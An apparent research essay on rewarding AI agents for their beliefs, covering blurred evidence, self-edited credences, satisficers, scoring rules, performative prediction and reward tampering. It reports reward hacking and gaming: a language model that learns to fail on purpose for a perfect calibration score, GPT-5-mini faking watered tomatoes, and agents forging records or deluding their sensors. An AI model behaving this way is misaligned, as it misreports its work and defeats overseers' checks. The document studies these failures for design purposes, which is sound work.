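The camera that achieves this passes every parcel on the right doorstep and about 7.9% of the misplaced ones. Suppose the robot uses it on 1,000 parcels, of which 600 are in the right place. The camera passes those 600 and about 32 of the other 400, so a parcel that passes has a 600/632, or about 95%, chance of being in the right place. The robot prefers this slightly blurred camera because it earns the reward about 632 times, whereas a perfect camera would earn it only 600 times.

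Of the parcels the robot is 95% sure about, 95% are where they should be, so it is well calibrated and isn't deceiving itself. But the customers are worse off than they would be with a perfect camera, which would have found all 400 misplaced parcels and let the robot go back for them. A lower threshold makes this much worse. With a threshold of 0.7, the robot could get its reward 86% of the time with a camera that mistakes 64% of failures for successes, and it would overlook about 257 misplaced parcels.

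Once the robot has passed its test, it has no reason to look again, because it could only lose. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove this for any sender who has chosen the best evidence. The robot can also pass without a specially designed camera, by taking a long series of blurry glances and stopping as soon as its credence reaches 0.95. If each glance moves its credence only slightly, its chance of success is still nearly 63%.

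The calculation assumes that the sender can't hide or distort a result once it arrives. A robot that could delete disappointing photographs could exceed the 63% limit, while one with a limited choice of cameras might not reach it. This kind of analysis can also apply to agents that make mistakes in reasoning. *Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (de Clippel and Zhang, 2020) extended concavification to many rules for updating beliefs other than the rational one.

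### The unwatched video tape

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, discussed a similar gamble in 2017 when he described an odd satisficer. A satisficer is an agent that accepts any good enough result instead of looking for the best one. The version in *Not all non-maximisers become maximisers* tries to keep its expected utility between two bounds, q and r.

A commenter asked whether such an agent, if it wanted an expected utility of at least 0.8, could seek out information that would convince it that its existing plan was that good. Armstrong replied that the agent couldn't bias its search for information, because of the conservation of expected evidence, but it could "play on the variance". Suppose it wants its credence in some claim to be between 0.4 and 0.6, and a video tape would settle whether the claim is true. If its credence is already in that range, it should not watch the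 tape. If its credence is 0.3, it could have somebody unreliable watch the tape and describe it vaguely, which might give it a 20% chance of ending up in the range.

Armstrong's 20% was only an illustration, and the string method gives a maximum of 75%. The payoff is 1 for credences between 0.4 and 0.6 and 0 elsewhere, so the string rises in a straight line from 0 at credence 0 to 1 at credence 0.4. Its height at 0.3 is therefore 0.3/0.4, or 75%. An ideally vague witness would achieve this maximum by leaving the agent with a credence of 0.4 three times out of four and 0 otherwise.

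The commenter then suggested that, if a news source nearly always favors a certain action, the agent could first modify itself to think the source is much more reliable than it is, and then read it. Armstrong answered that the agent would have to decide to bias itself while it was still unbiased, so this would not get around the conservation of expected evidence.

Whether he was right depends on what the agent values. Take the robot with credence 0.6 again, and suppose a useless tracking service reports "delivered" for every parcel. At present the robot knows this, so reading the report would leave its credence at 0.6. It could edit itself to believe that the service reports "delivered" for only 1% of undelivered parcels. After reading the report, it would then have a credence of

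```
0.6 / (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.01) = 0.993
```

Armstrong's reply is correct if the robot values parcels on doorsteps. The unbiased robot sees that the edit would leave the chance of a successful delivery at 0.6, so it gains nothing from the edit. The reply fails for a robot with U(c) = c, because that robot, which also decides while it is unbiased, correctly predicts that the edit will raise its later credence from 0.6 to 0.993.

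This doesn't violate conservation of expected evidence, which applies to one set of probabilities at a time. By the edited robot's probabilities, there is a 0.604 chance that the report will read "delivered" and a 0.396 chance that it won't, and its expected later credence is still 0.6. But the robot has different probabilities when it decides to make the edit, because it knows then that the report will read "delivered".

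The goal of Armstrong's agent was for its expected utility, as calculated when it chose, to be within the bounds. The commenter ended by describing an AI whose main objective was to make itself think it had an 80% chance of success. They seem to have been talking about different agents, and each was right about the agent he had in mind.

Self-editing of this sort would also give the robot a reason to avoid good evidence. The economics paper *Information Validates the Prior* considers two rational people, Anne and Bob, who start with different credences. Under certain conditions, Anne expects more informative evidence to move Bob's opinion closer to hers, on average. Suppose Anne is the robot now, with credence 0.6, and Bob is the same robot after it has edited its credence up to 0.9. With no further evidence, the edited robot will stay at 0.9. If it then uses a camera that is right 80% of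 the time, the unedited robot expects its later credence to average about 0.85. With a perfect camera, the expected average is 0.6. A robot that planned to inflate its confidence would therefore expect the highest later credence if it also disabled its camera.

### Stopping at 95% certainty

A designer might also want a confidence threshold to stop an agent from working too hard. Arbital's *Mild optimization*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, gives the example of an AI whose task is to paint one car pink. Its utility is 1 if at least one car is pink and 0 otherwise, so painting a second car adds no utility in itself. But the AI still ranks a plan with a 0.9999 chance of success above one with a 0.999 chance. It will turn all reachable matter into pink cars if doing so slightly raises the chance that at least one car is pink.

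The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the same point about paperclips in his book *Superintelligence*. The reading group guide *Superintelligence 12* summarises his argument that an agent that wants only to make ten paperclips will never find it best to stop. Once it seems to have made ten, it can always do a little better by becoming more certain that there really are ten. Bostrom's reason is that the agent may never entirely rule out that it hallucinated the paperclips or remembers them falsely.

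This is consistent with the conservation of expected evidence. Counting again can't raise the agent's expected credence that the ten paperclips are already there, but it lets the agent replace a missing one. If the agent starts with credence 0.99 and the recount is perfect, this raises its chance of success by 0.01, the probability that a paperclip was missing. An agent with U(c) = c would gain nothing from a recount if it had no wire left to make a replacement. An agent with a threshold of 0.999 would still want the recount, because its current credence is worth nothing to it and a recount would probably raise that credence above the threshold.

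The instruction "stop once you are 95% sure", which seems like an obvious fix, can describe two designs. One rewards the agent for having a credence of at least 0.95 afterwards. This is the threshold robot with the blurred camera, which has an incentive to forge evidence. The other lets the agent carry out any plan that it now expects to succeed with probability 0.95 or more. Arbital considers this second design, which doesn't reward later beliefs and so gives the robot no reason to corrupt them.

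The weakness of satisficing is that it permits moderate effort without requiring it. Even an extreme plan passes the 0.95 test if its chance of success is 0.99999999. The agent could also pass by building a second AI that maximises, or by rewriting itself as one. Arbital suggests that this might often be easy, since at many steps in a program, picking the highest-ranked option takes no more work than picking a random good one. Arbital calls satisficing consistent but not stable, because a satisficer approves of other ways of thinking as well as its own.

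Armstrong had gone further in 2011, in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, with an example of a satisficer that turns itself into a maximiser to meet its target better. One participant in the surrounding discussions correctly objected that a satisficer already above its target has no such incentive, but an agent will often start below its target. Another asked why the agent would become a maximiser when it could more easily set its stored expected utility to the largest number the computer allows. This works only if the program checks this stored value.

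Armstrong's doubly bounded satisficer avoids one part of the problem, because a maximiser might overshoot the upper bound. But it can still follow an extreme plan some of the time. For example, it could keep its expected utility near 0.5 by tossing a coin to decide whether to pursue the goal as hard as it can or do nothing. Armstrong called the agent odd and not directly useful, and said in the discussion that it would usually modify itself into something else very quickly.

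The later SatisfIA project has worked on agents that aim at a target instead of a maximum. *Aspiration-based non-maximizing AI agent designs* describes the simplest form, in which the agent tries to make the expected value of some variable equal to a given number. If that variable were the parcel robot's later credence and the number were 0.8, driving would meet the target exactly. But if the robot could forge its records, it could also meet the target by forging them 81% of the time and otherwise staying idle, because 0.81 × 0.99 is about 0.8. So giving up maximisation doesn't fix an objective that counts a forged belief as a success.

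The quantilizer, proposed by Jessica Taylor, does limit the damage somewhat by picking at random from, say, the top 1% of outcomes instead of taking the best. Suppose the parcel robot has 10,000 equally ordinary plans, one of which is the forgery, and it ranks them by later credence. A maximiser chooses the forgery every time. A quantilizer chooses it one time in 100, because the top 1% contains 100 plans. Arbital discusses the idea mainly because a quantilizer doesn't treat turning itself into a maximiser as equally acceptable. However, a quantilizer will tend to fall short of good results that are very unlikely in the ordinary course of events. The example also relies on forgeries being rare among the robot's ordinary plans.

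### People who value their beliefs

Economists have studied similar choices in people, because people often seem to care about what they believe as well as what happens to them. *Information Avoidance* (Golman, Hagmann and Loewenstein, 2017) reviews cases where people turn down free information that they know is available. In one experiment, 5% of participants gave up $10 to avoid learning whether they had a common form of herpes. For the sexually transmitted form, which most of them considered more serious, 16% did so. Investors also check their portfolios less often when the stock market is down.

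Concave utility over beliefs would explain this, at least when the information has no practical use. But Golman and colleagues think it predicts more avoidance than researchers find. In one experiment, people paid to learn a fact that could not have changed which choice was best. A threshold gives a narrower explanation. Further evidence can disappoint someone who has just enough evidence to think of themselves as competent, but it can hardly elate them. The robot is in the same position at 0.95.

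Refusing to look at evidence can keep a person's credence from moving, but it can't raise it on average. The same is true of spoiling a test of one's own ability. In a classic experiment, psychologists gave participants a set of questions, told them they had done well whatever their answers, and then offered them a choice of drugs before a second test. People who had faced insoluble questions, and so had reason to think their success was a fluke, were more likely to choose the drug that would impair their performance. A bad result would then reveal little about their ability. Unlike blurring a camera, this tactic also makes failure more likely.

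Golman and colleagues also include biased interpretation and forgetting, which can raise average credence. Suppose someone with a credence of 0.6 is equally likely to hear good news, which should move them to 0.8, or bad news, which should move them to 0.4. If they accept the good news and ignore the bad, they will end up at 0.8 or 0.6, an average of 0.7. There is some evidence that people do this. In one study, participants raised their predictions of their final scores after encouraging hints about their intelligence or attractiveness, but did not lower them as much after discouraging hints, even though the experimenters paid for accuracy.

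People also seem to act on beliefs they protect in this way. Many people at risk of Huntington's disease, an inherited illness, decline the genetic test. Their major life decisions resemble those of people who have tested negative and differ greatly from those of people who have tested positive.

Brunnermeier and Parker (2005), in *Optimal Expectations*, assume a much greater power over belief. In their model, people enjoy looking forward to good outcomes, so optimism makes them happier now, but it also leads them to make worse decisions. The beliefs a person holds are the ones that give the highest average happiness over a lifetime. For an investor who chooses a portfolio in one period and spends the proceeds in the next, leaving aside discounting, that average is

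```
well-being = 1/2 × (expected utility by the investor's own beliefs)
           + 1/2 × (expected utility by the true probabilities)
```

Some optimism usually leaves an agent better off, because the benefit of a small bias grows in proportion to its size, while the harm grows with its square. Suppose a bias of size b adds 0.2 × b in pleasant anticipation and loses b² through bad decisions. A bias of 0.01 gains 0.002 and loses only 0.0001. The net benefit is largest at a bias of 0.1, which gains 0.02 and loses 0.01, and it falls to zero at 0.2.

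In one of Brunnermeier and Parker's examples, a risky asset does well with probability 0.75. In the resulting market, every investor gets that probability wrong. The 78% who buy the asset put it at 0.82, and the 22% who bet against the asset put it at 0.38.

These investors receive their whole set of beliefs at the start and update rationally ever after, so conservation of expected evidence holds by their own probabilities. Their confidence rose before any evidence arrived, much as the parcel robot's did when it edited its opinion of the tracking service. Brunnermeier and Parker don't allow anyone to believe in an impossible event, so a person can be sure of winning a lottery only with a ticket. They also describe the process that sets the beliefs as hard-wired and subconscious. People don't know that they may be biased, so they can't work backwards to the true probabilities. A robot that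 knew how its designer had chosen its starting credences might be able to.

*A Behavioral Defense of Rational Expectations* considers an agent of this kind with no limits on what it can believe. Its result depends on its own effort, which is unpleasant, and on luck, which averages zero. If it needs a total of b and knows how luck behaves, its best choice is to supply b/2 through effort. If it can believe whatever it likes, it becomes certain that luck will supply all of b. It then makes no effort and gets the most pleasure possible from anticipation, but its result will on average fall short of what it expected.

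## Does rewarding accuracy instead of confidence solve the problem?

Suppose that every evening the parcel robot states a confidence, q, that the day's parcel arrived, and that its reward is q. It gets the most reward by stating 1, whether or not the parcel arrived. It can do this without deceiving itself, since it can keep accurate records, hold a credence of 0.2 and still state 1. The obvious response is to reward the robot for stating a confidence that matches what happened.

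### Proper scoring rules

A scoring rule turns a stated probability and an outcome into a number. Let a be 1 if the parcel arrived and 0 if it didn't. Two common rules are

```
Brier score:  −(q − a)²
log score:    a × ln q + (1 − a) × ln(1 − q)
```

Many authors write these as penalties. With the minus signs, higher is better and the best possible score is 0.

A scoring rule is proper if an agent with credence p gets its best expected score by stating p, and strictly proper if every other statement does worse. For the Brier score,

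```
expected score = −p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q²
               = −(q − p)² − p(1 − p)
```

Only the first term of the second line depends on q, and it is best when q = p. Here is what a robot with credence 0.7 can expect from four statements.

| Stated confidence | Reward equal to q | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.25 | −0.69 |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | −0.21 | −0.61 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | −0.25 | −0.76 |
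| 1 | 1 | −0.30 | −∞ |

Stating 0.7 gives the best expected score under both scoring rules. The penalty for false certainty is unlimited under the log score and at most 1 under the Brier score.

### A perfect score for certain failure

An honest robot states q = p, so its expected Brier score is −p(1 − p). Unlike a weather forecaster, the robot can change p through its own actions. If it attempts a delivery with a 70% chance of success, its expected score is −0.21. If it leaves the parcel in the depot and states a 0% chance of success, it gets a perfect score of 0.

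Certain success would also score 0, but it is rarely achievable. A robot that succeeds 70% of the time gains by improving, since a 90% chance of success has an expected score of −0.09, but it gains more by giving up, because certain failure scores 0. The robot then delivers no parcels, even though it is honest and perfectly calibrated, with no false beliefs or forged records.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, saw this happen in a language model. They took a model that answered 63% of a set of questions correctly and trained it further with the Brier score as its only reward. Its accuracy fell to zero while its calibration became perfect, because it learned to give empty or trivial answers and state a confidence of 0.

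### Adding a reward for success

Their remedy is to add 1 to the reward when the answer is correct:

```
reward = a − (q − a)²
```

The extra term doesn't depend on q, so stating p is still best. For an agent that does so,

```
expected reward = p − p(1 − p) = p²
```

This rises as p goes from 0 to 1. Driving to the customer, which has a 0.8 chance of success, is worth 0.64, and staying in the depot is worth 0. Among honest answers, the highest reward now goes to the one most likely to be correct.

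The size of the bonus affects which jobs the robot will accept. If a correct answer earned only 0.5, the expected reward would be p² − 0.5p, which is negative for every p below 0.5, so the robot would refuse any job it was more likely to fail than to complete.

The proof also assumes that the agent has the same information when it states its confidence, whichever option it chose. A robot that reports in the evening may break this assumption. Suppose it can hand the parcel over in person, which works 60% of the time and lets it see the result, or leave it behind the building, which works 75% of the time but doesn't let it see the result. If it hands the parcel over, it can always correctly state 1 or 0, so its expected reward is 0.6. If it leaves the parcel, it states 0.75, and its expected reward is 0.75² = 0.5625. It therefore chooses the method that delivers fewer parcels. Asking for its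 confidence before it sets out would fix this, and so would a bonus of 2 for success.

On the other hand, the combined reward gives the robot a reason to check its work, because p² is the same convex function that made checking the doorstep worthwhile earlier.

### Why the log score fails

It might seem that any proper scoring rule would do in place of the Brier score. With the log score, an honest agent expects

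```
p + p × ln p + (1 − p) × ln(1 − p)
```

| Chance of success | Brier alone | Success + Brier | Success + log |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | −0.21 | 0.09 | −0.31 |
| 0.6 | −0.24 | 0.36 | −0.07 |
| 0.8 | −0.16 | 0.64 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

At p = 0.6 the total is about −0.07, so certain failure still wins. It wins until the chance of success reaches about 65%.

Damani and colleagues prove a general condition. Let S(p, 1) be the penalty for stating p and succeeding, and S(p, 0) the penalty for stating p and failing. The reward always favors the likelier success if and only if

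```
bonus for success ≥ S(p, 1) − S(p, 0)   for every p from 0 to 1
```

The right-hand side is the extra penalty an agent receives if it succeeds after stating p, compared with failing. This is large when p is small, because a low stated confidence is inaccurate if the agent succeeds. For the Brier score it is (1 − p)² − p² = 1 − 2p, which is never more than 1, so a bonus of 1 is enough. For the log score it is ln((1 − p)/p), which grows without limit as p approaches 0, so no finite bonus is enough for every p.

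A larger bonus shrinks the problem, though. With a bonus of 5, failing on purpose beats making an honest attempt only when the chance of success is below about 2%. A designer who knew that the agent would never face tasks that hard could probably accept this.

Damani and colleagues compared the log score and the Brier score in a guessing game. The model saw between zero and five draws from an unknown distribution over five options and had to predict the next draw. It could also answer −1, which was always wrong, and report a confidence of 0. The model soon gave this answer nearly every time under the log score, for an accuracy of 0%, but made real guesses under the Brier score and got 34.4% right.

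But when they used the log score for ordinary factual questions, the model kept an accuracy of 59.5% and showed no sign of using the trick. They suggest that this depends on the data and the size of the model. Another possible reason is that the instructions for the guessing game included a wrong answer the model could give, whereas with factual questions it would have had to discover by itself that a deliberate mistake was useful.

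### Training a language model with both rewards

In their main experiment, Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a fairly small language model, on 20,000 factual questions from HotpotQA, each of which requires combining information from two paragraphs. Each question came with eight paragraphs. For a third of the questions the researchers removed one of the two necessary paragraphs, and for another third they removed both, so the model often had good reason to be unsure. For each question, the model wrote out its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong with the answer, and how confident it was.

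The researchers rewarded one version of the model only for correct answers and trained another with the combined reward, a method they call reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). They measured calibration error by sorting the answers into ten groups by stated confidence and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy. They also tested both versions on six sets of questions unlike those used in training.

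| | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Unfamiliar accuracy | Unfamiliar calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness + Brier | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

On HotpotQA, the combined reward nearly eliminated the calibration error and lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. On unfamiliar questions, it halved the error to 21 points, which is still large. The model also sometimes gave high confidence to several answers that could not all be true.

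A model that was right 62% of the time could get a low calibration error by stating 62% confidence in every answer, so it also matters whether the model is more confident in its right answers than its wrong ones. When one right and one wrong answer are picked at random, the RLCR model gives the right one higher confidence about 69% of the time, compared with 50%, or chance, for the model rewarded only for correctness.

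Most of the improvement in calibration seems to have come from the reward rather than from having the model analyse its uncertainty. Asking the correctness-only model for this analysis, without changing its training, reduced its calibration error only from 0.37 to 0.34. Removing the analysis from the RLCR model raised its error only from 0.03 to 0.09. The researchers also tried a cruder reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and 0.5 for declining to answer. This left an error of 0.31, presumably because the model learns only whether its chance of being right is above one half.

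Later results are less favorable on accuracy. Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, trained three models on mathematics problems with RLCR. Compared with rewarding only correctness, RLCR lowered accuracy on mathematics tests by 2.0 points for Qwen2.5-7B, 0.6 for the newer Qwen3-8B and 7.4 for a version of Llama-8B. This doesn't contradict the p² result, which describes the best behavior under the reward, not what a model reaches after limited training. But it means a designer can't assume that training for calibration will preserve accuracy.

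Lee and Lee's own method asks the model for a second confidence, r, that its reasoning is sound. It subtracts an extra penalty from the RLCR reward:

```
answer correct:  weight₁ × (q − r)²
answer wrong:    weight₂ × r²
```

For the Llama model, this recovered more than half of the lost accuracy and reduced the calibration error on unfamiliar questions from 0.28 to 0.19. In theory, however, the extra penalty makes the rule improper. If both weights were 1, a model with a 70% chance of being right would do best to state a confidence of about 58%. The penalty may therefore work partly by lowering an overconfident model's stated confidence, and it could make a well-calibrated model underconfident. The penalty doesn't bring back the incentive to fail, since the best expected reward still rises with p.

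### Someone else has to mark the answer

All of these rewards include *a*, so something has to determine whether each answer is correct. In the HotpotQA experiment, a program compared the model's answer with a stored correct one. For mathematics, Damani and colleagues used only problems with numerical answers, because errors in automatic marking could destabilise training.

If a comes from the robot's own delivery records, the robot can forge an entry, as in the earlier sections, state a confidence of 1 and get the full reward of 1, compared with 0.64 for driving. Measured against the records, it is also perfectly calibrated. A scoring rule rewards the robot for matching its stated confidence to the judge's output, whatever that output is, so it can't stop the robot from tampering with the judge. Rewards that use a model's confidence with no outside judge lack even this check.

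Designers can apply a scoring rule more directly when the answers are known and the list of options is fixed. *Narrow Decision Models* (Antunes, Schmith and colleagues, 2026) describes a small model that decides, for example, which office should handle a court document. The researchers use proper scoring rules as the training objective, which they say leads to the same optimum as a calibration reward with less noise. Training doesn't reward the model for failing in this case, because its stated probabilities don't change which office is the right one. Their first model for real legal documents agreed with an existing language model classifier on 91% of the documents held back for testing, though the classifier could be wrong.

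### Beliefs that change what is true

Philosophers found the same conflict when studying belief alone. Epistemic utility theory uses decision theory to explain the rules of rational belief. It values beliefs for their accuracy, which it usually measures with a proper scoring rule. In 2013 the philosopher Hilary Greaves challenged this approach with cases in which believing something changes what is true. Konek and Levinstein discuss the hardest of these cases in *The Foundations of Epistemic Decision Theory*.

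Emily is walking through a garden and sees a child playing in front of her. Ten more children are in a summerhouse, and they can read her mind. If her credence that there is a child in front of her is x, each of the ten will come out to play with probability 1 − 0.5x. Emily has to choose a credence about the child she sees and one about each of the others. If she matches the others' actual chances, her total expected Brier penalty is

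```
(1 − x)² + 10 × (1 − 0.5x) × 0.5x
```

If she believes her eyes (x = 1), she has no penalty for the first child, but she can only give a credence of 0.5 to each of the other ten coming out, so her total penalty is 2.5. If she becomes certain that there is no child in front of her (x = 0), her penalty for that belief is 1, but all ten will come out and she can be sure of it, so her total is also 1. Her beliefs are therefore most accurate overall when she denies that the child she can plainly see is there.

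With only three children in the summerhouse, the honest total would be 0.75 and the bribe would fail. But Konek and Levinstein point out that, for any measure of accuracy, there is a case where such a bribe works. Greaves concludes that accuracy-first theories approve of these bribes, although accepting one looks clearly irrational.

### Matching the world or changing it

Carr's *Epistemic Utility Theory and the Aim of Belief* uses a simpler case with no bribe. A perfectly reliable yoga teacher tells you that your chance of doing a handstand will equal your credence that you will do it. With credence x, your expected Brier score is −x(1 − x), the same formula as for the robot that could choose its own chance of success. Credences of 0 and 1 both guarantee perfect accuracy. Greaves accepted that only these two credences are rational in a similar case, but Carr disagrees.

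Carr gives three reasons why a credence of 0.5 can be reasonable. You might have good evidence, perhaps from brain scans, that you stay uncertain in such situations. The teacher's information also supports success no more than failure. And it would be odd if the same evidence supported certainty of success and certainty of failure but nothing in between.

The disagreement depends on how to calculate the expected accuracy of a credence c. If w stands for a way the world could be, the two methods are

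```
with its effects:     sum over w of P(w | you adopt c) × accuracy of c in w
without its effects:  sum over w of P(w) × accuracy of c in w
```

Suppose your current credence in the handstand is 0.5. If you count the effects of adopting a credence, a credence of 1 scores a perfect 0, because adopting it would make the handstand certain. If you ignore those effects, it scores −0.5 on average, because the handstand fails in half of the worlds you now consider possible. Keeping 0.5 scores −0.25 either way. You would therefore become certain under the first method and stay at 0.5 under the second.

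Carr favors the second method, since rational belief should match the world and not change the world to match itself. But the method marks down a credence of 1 even though you know it would be perfectly accurate if you adopted it. Carr therefore thinks the method's defenders need a different justification from their usual one, that it makes people's beliefs as accurate as possible.

Konek and Levinstein offer one by separating a state of belief from the act of adopting it. In an example they borrow from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, a man shops from a list while a detective writes down what he buys. If the list says butter and he buys margarine, the mistake is in what he did, but if the detective then writes down butter, the mistake is in the notes. Acts are good when they make the world fit what someone wants, whereas beliefs are good when they fit the world. Taking the bribe gets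 Emily the most accuracy, but it puts her in an irrational state, because she would then know that a more accurate set of beliefs was available.

This seems right about belief, but a designer can't use it directly. The reward arrives after the statement has had its effects, and it is the same whether the statement was accurate from the start or became accurate because of those effects.

### Forecasts that influence their own outcomes

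The usual theory of scoring rules avoids this problem by assuming, as McCarthy wrote in 1956, that neither the forecaster nor the client can influence the event (quoted in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, 2025). Chan dropped this assumption for yes-or-no forecasts in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022). He showed that strictly proper rules can reward experts for manipulating the world, and he constructed a simple class of rules that avoids this in his model.

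Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) treated the problem more generally in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*. They had in mind an AI that only makes predictions, which some researchers have proposed as a safer design than one that acts. Let f(q) be the probability of an event after the AI publicly predicts it with probability q. A prediction is honest if f(q) = q, so that the AI still believes it after making it.

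In their example, a newspaper's AI predicts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers decide whether to withdraw their money:

```
f(q) = q − 1.5 × (q − 0.1)(q − 0.6)(q − 0.9)
```

The honest predictions are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. Under the Brier score, 0.1 and 0.9 each have an expected score of −0.09, and 0.6 has −0.24. The AI can score higher by predicting a run with certainty, which raises the chance of a run to 94.6% and gives an expected score of −0.054. A forecaster that only maximizes its score would therefore almost certainly bring down a bank that had a 90% chance of surviving under an honest forecast of 0.1.

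Even when only one prediction is honest, a dishonest one can score better. Suppose the chance of a run is 0.3 plus half the prediction, so that 0.6 is the only honest prediction. Predicting 0.6 scores −0.24, but predicting 1 raises the chance to 0.8 and scores −0.20. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every strictly proper rule has cases like this. They also show that, if the influence of predictions varies smoothly and at random, the best-scoring prediction is almost never an honest one strictly between 0 and 1.

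For events with two outcomes, a designer who knows a limit on the expert's influence can choose a scoring rule that makes the highest-scoring prediction as close to honest as desired. But the expert might then earn millions of dollars for accuracy near a probability of 2/3 and only a few cents near 1/2. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small. In simulations of 948 random cases with five outcomes, the highest-scoring prediction was an average distance of 0.10 from the resulting probabilities.

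Oesterheld and colleagues suggest changing what the expert optimises instead of changing the score. The expert treats the probabilities that resulted from its last prediction as fixed, makes the best prediction for them, and repeats. In the case with one honest answer, an expert that starts at 1 moves to 0.8, 0.7 and 0.65, and approaches 0.6. This is close to Carr's second method, because the effects of a new prediction don't count in its favor. For the bank, an expert that starts at 0.5 ends near 0.1, while one that starts at 0.7 ends near 0.9. Both final predictions are honest, and neither expert picked its prediction for the score it would bring, but the second bank probably still fails.

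An agent that delivers parcels or answers questions is supposed to influence its success, so its designer can't treat the outcome as fixed for everything the agent does, but can for its confidence statement. Damani and colleagues tried something like this. They started from the model that had learned from correctness alone and let the Brier reward change only the part of the response after the answer. Accuracy stayed at 62.0% and calibration error fell to 0.08, with no separate bonus for success. However, the stated confidences were less useful than those from RLCR, ranking a right answer above a wrong one only 53% of the time.

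## Can reward based on the agent's model of the world remove the incentive?

A scoring rule rewards the parcel robot for agreeing with a judge, so the robot can gain reward by corrupting the judge. A designer could try to isolate or encrypt the program that computes the reward. Everitt and colleagues don't expect this to keep working, because a capable enough agent may find a way around most defences. They look instead for designs in which the agent gains nothing by tampering. One of these designs develops the model-based utility function, which Bill Hibbard proposed in 2012.

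### Computing utility from a learned model

Hibbard's agent first infers a model of its environment from everything it has done and observed, then computes utility from the variables in that model. For the parcel robot, one variable might be the parcel's location, and utility would be 1 when that variable's value is "doorstep".

Hibbard argued for the design with two small examples. The parcel robot can illustrate the same mechanism. Suppose every customer has two gates, one locked and one unlocked, and a sign shows which one is unlocked. A robot that can read the sign delivers 95% of its parcels, and one that has to guess delivers 50%. The robot also has a delusion box that can replace its camera image with an image of a parcel on a doorstep.

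| Utility computed from | Honest camera | Fake picture |
|---|---|---|
| The latest picture | 0.95 | 1 |
| The model's "location" variable | 0.95 | 0.5 |

The model-based robot remembers setting the box, so it doesn't count the fake picture as evidence about the parcel. The fake picture would add nothing to its utility and would hide the sign, so the robot leaves the camera alone, but only because it needs the camera. Once the parcel is on the step and there is nothing left to look for, the fake picture would neither raise nor lower the robot's utility, so the robot has no reason to switch it on or leave it off.

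This argument assumes that the robot's model is right about the box. A robot that had never learned that the box changes its pictures would believe the fake ones.

It also assumes that the designer can find the "location" variable. The robot learns its model after the designer has written the utility function, so the designer can't know in advance how the model will represent a parcel. Hibbard proposed writing the utility function as a specification that the agent matches to structures in whatever model it learns. He accepted that such specifications build in assumptions about the environment and won't work in every possible one, but he expected them to work for agents that people design for the physical world.

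Finally, the utility function has to depend on the right part of the world. Everitt and Hutter point out that the world includes the agent's sensors. A utility function that gives 1 whenever the reward sensor reads 1 is formally a function of the state of the world, but it fully rewards self-delusion. They therefore divide the state into the condition of the sensors and everything else, which they call the inner state. If utility depends only on the inner state, the agent has no incentive to delude itself. If changing the sensors can alter utility by at most ε, the incentive is correspondingly small.

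### Tracing the routes to reward

Everitt and colleagues compare designs using causal influence diagrams. A square stands for a decision, a diamond for the quantity the agent tries to raise, and a circle for anything else that matters. A solid arrow means one thing can influence another. A dotted arrow into a square shows what the agent knows when it decides.

An agent can have a reason to influence something only if arrows lead from one of its decisions to that thing and then on to a diamond. A parcel robot that gets its reward from a position sensor has two such routes:

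```
decision → parcel's location → sensor reading → reward
decision → sensor's settings → sensor reading → reward
```

The designer wants the robot to use only the upper route. The diagram can't prove that the robot will use the lower one, because an arrow shows only that influence is possible. But if a diagram contains no such route, the incentive doesn't exist, however capable the agent is. This conclusion holds only if the diagram is accurate, since each missing arrow is an assumption about the world.

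Everitt and colleagues call the lower route tampering with the input to the reward function, and illustrate it with the fake diamonds described earlier. The agent sees only the four squares above and to the right of it, and its reward depends on the diamonds it currently sees in the goal area. Each visit to a special square adds one fake diamond to its view, but a fifth fake clears them all. The agent gets the most reward by collecting four fakes and walking to the goal area. The intended task only requires it to step up, step right and stop.

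Language models sometimes behave as if they had found such a route. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) gave several models text versions of a well-known set of safety tests. In one, the agent should water tomatoes, but it can also step on a square that makes every tomato look watered. A hidden reward counts only real watering. GPT-5-mini earned an observed reward of 13.26 but a hidden reward of 3.41, while Qwen3-235B-Instruct got 5.01 on both. The prompts didn't state the goal, so the models may not have known that the square was a cheat.

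A reward function that took the agent's whole history as input could reward only the moves up, right and stop. Everitt and colleagues note that such a function exists whenever some fixed sequence of choices reliably completes the task, but a designer who could write it might as well program the moves directly. They also recast Hibbard's approach as belief-based reward, in which the reward function takes the agent's belief state as input and observations matter only as evidence. A belief state is a convenient summary of a long history, but Everitt and colleagues leave open whether a history-based or a belief-based reward function would be easier to design.

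Belief-based reward is an epistemic-state objective, but it doesn't automatically reward a forged delivery. As with the fake diamonds, the robot gets no reward as long as it remembers the forgery. To get the reward, it would have to change its belief state by some means other than updating on evidence, or change the model that produces that state.

The deliberately blurred camera discussed earlier needs no such tampering, so the agent could still use it. Everitt and colleagues suggest giving reward only when it is clear that the agent has finished the task, which amounts to setting a high threshold. This reduces the gain from blurring the camera. For a robot with credence 0.6, a threshold of 0.95 let the blurred camera raise the chance of reward from 60% to 63%. A threshold of 0.999 would limit that chance to 60.06%. However, a robot with ordinary sensors might rarely become that confident,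 even when it has succeeded.

### When the model changes its code

Two predictive models can encode the same belief differently. In Everitt and colleagues' example, one model represents 90% confidence in the first of two possibilities as (0.9, 0.1), and another represents it as (0.1, 0.9).

Suppose the parcel robot's reward is the first number, which stands for its credence that the parcel arrived. Driving earns 0.8 on average and staying in the depot earns 0. Overnight, further training produces a new model that stores the two numbers in the opposite order. The reward function still reads the first number, which now stands for the credence that the parcel did *not* arrive. Driving now earns 0.2 on average and staying earns 1, so the robot stays in the depot. Its beliefs are accurate on both days, and nobody has changed the reward function.

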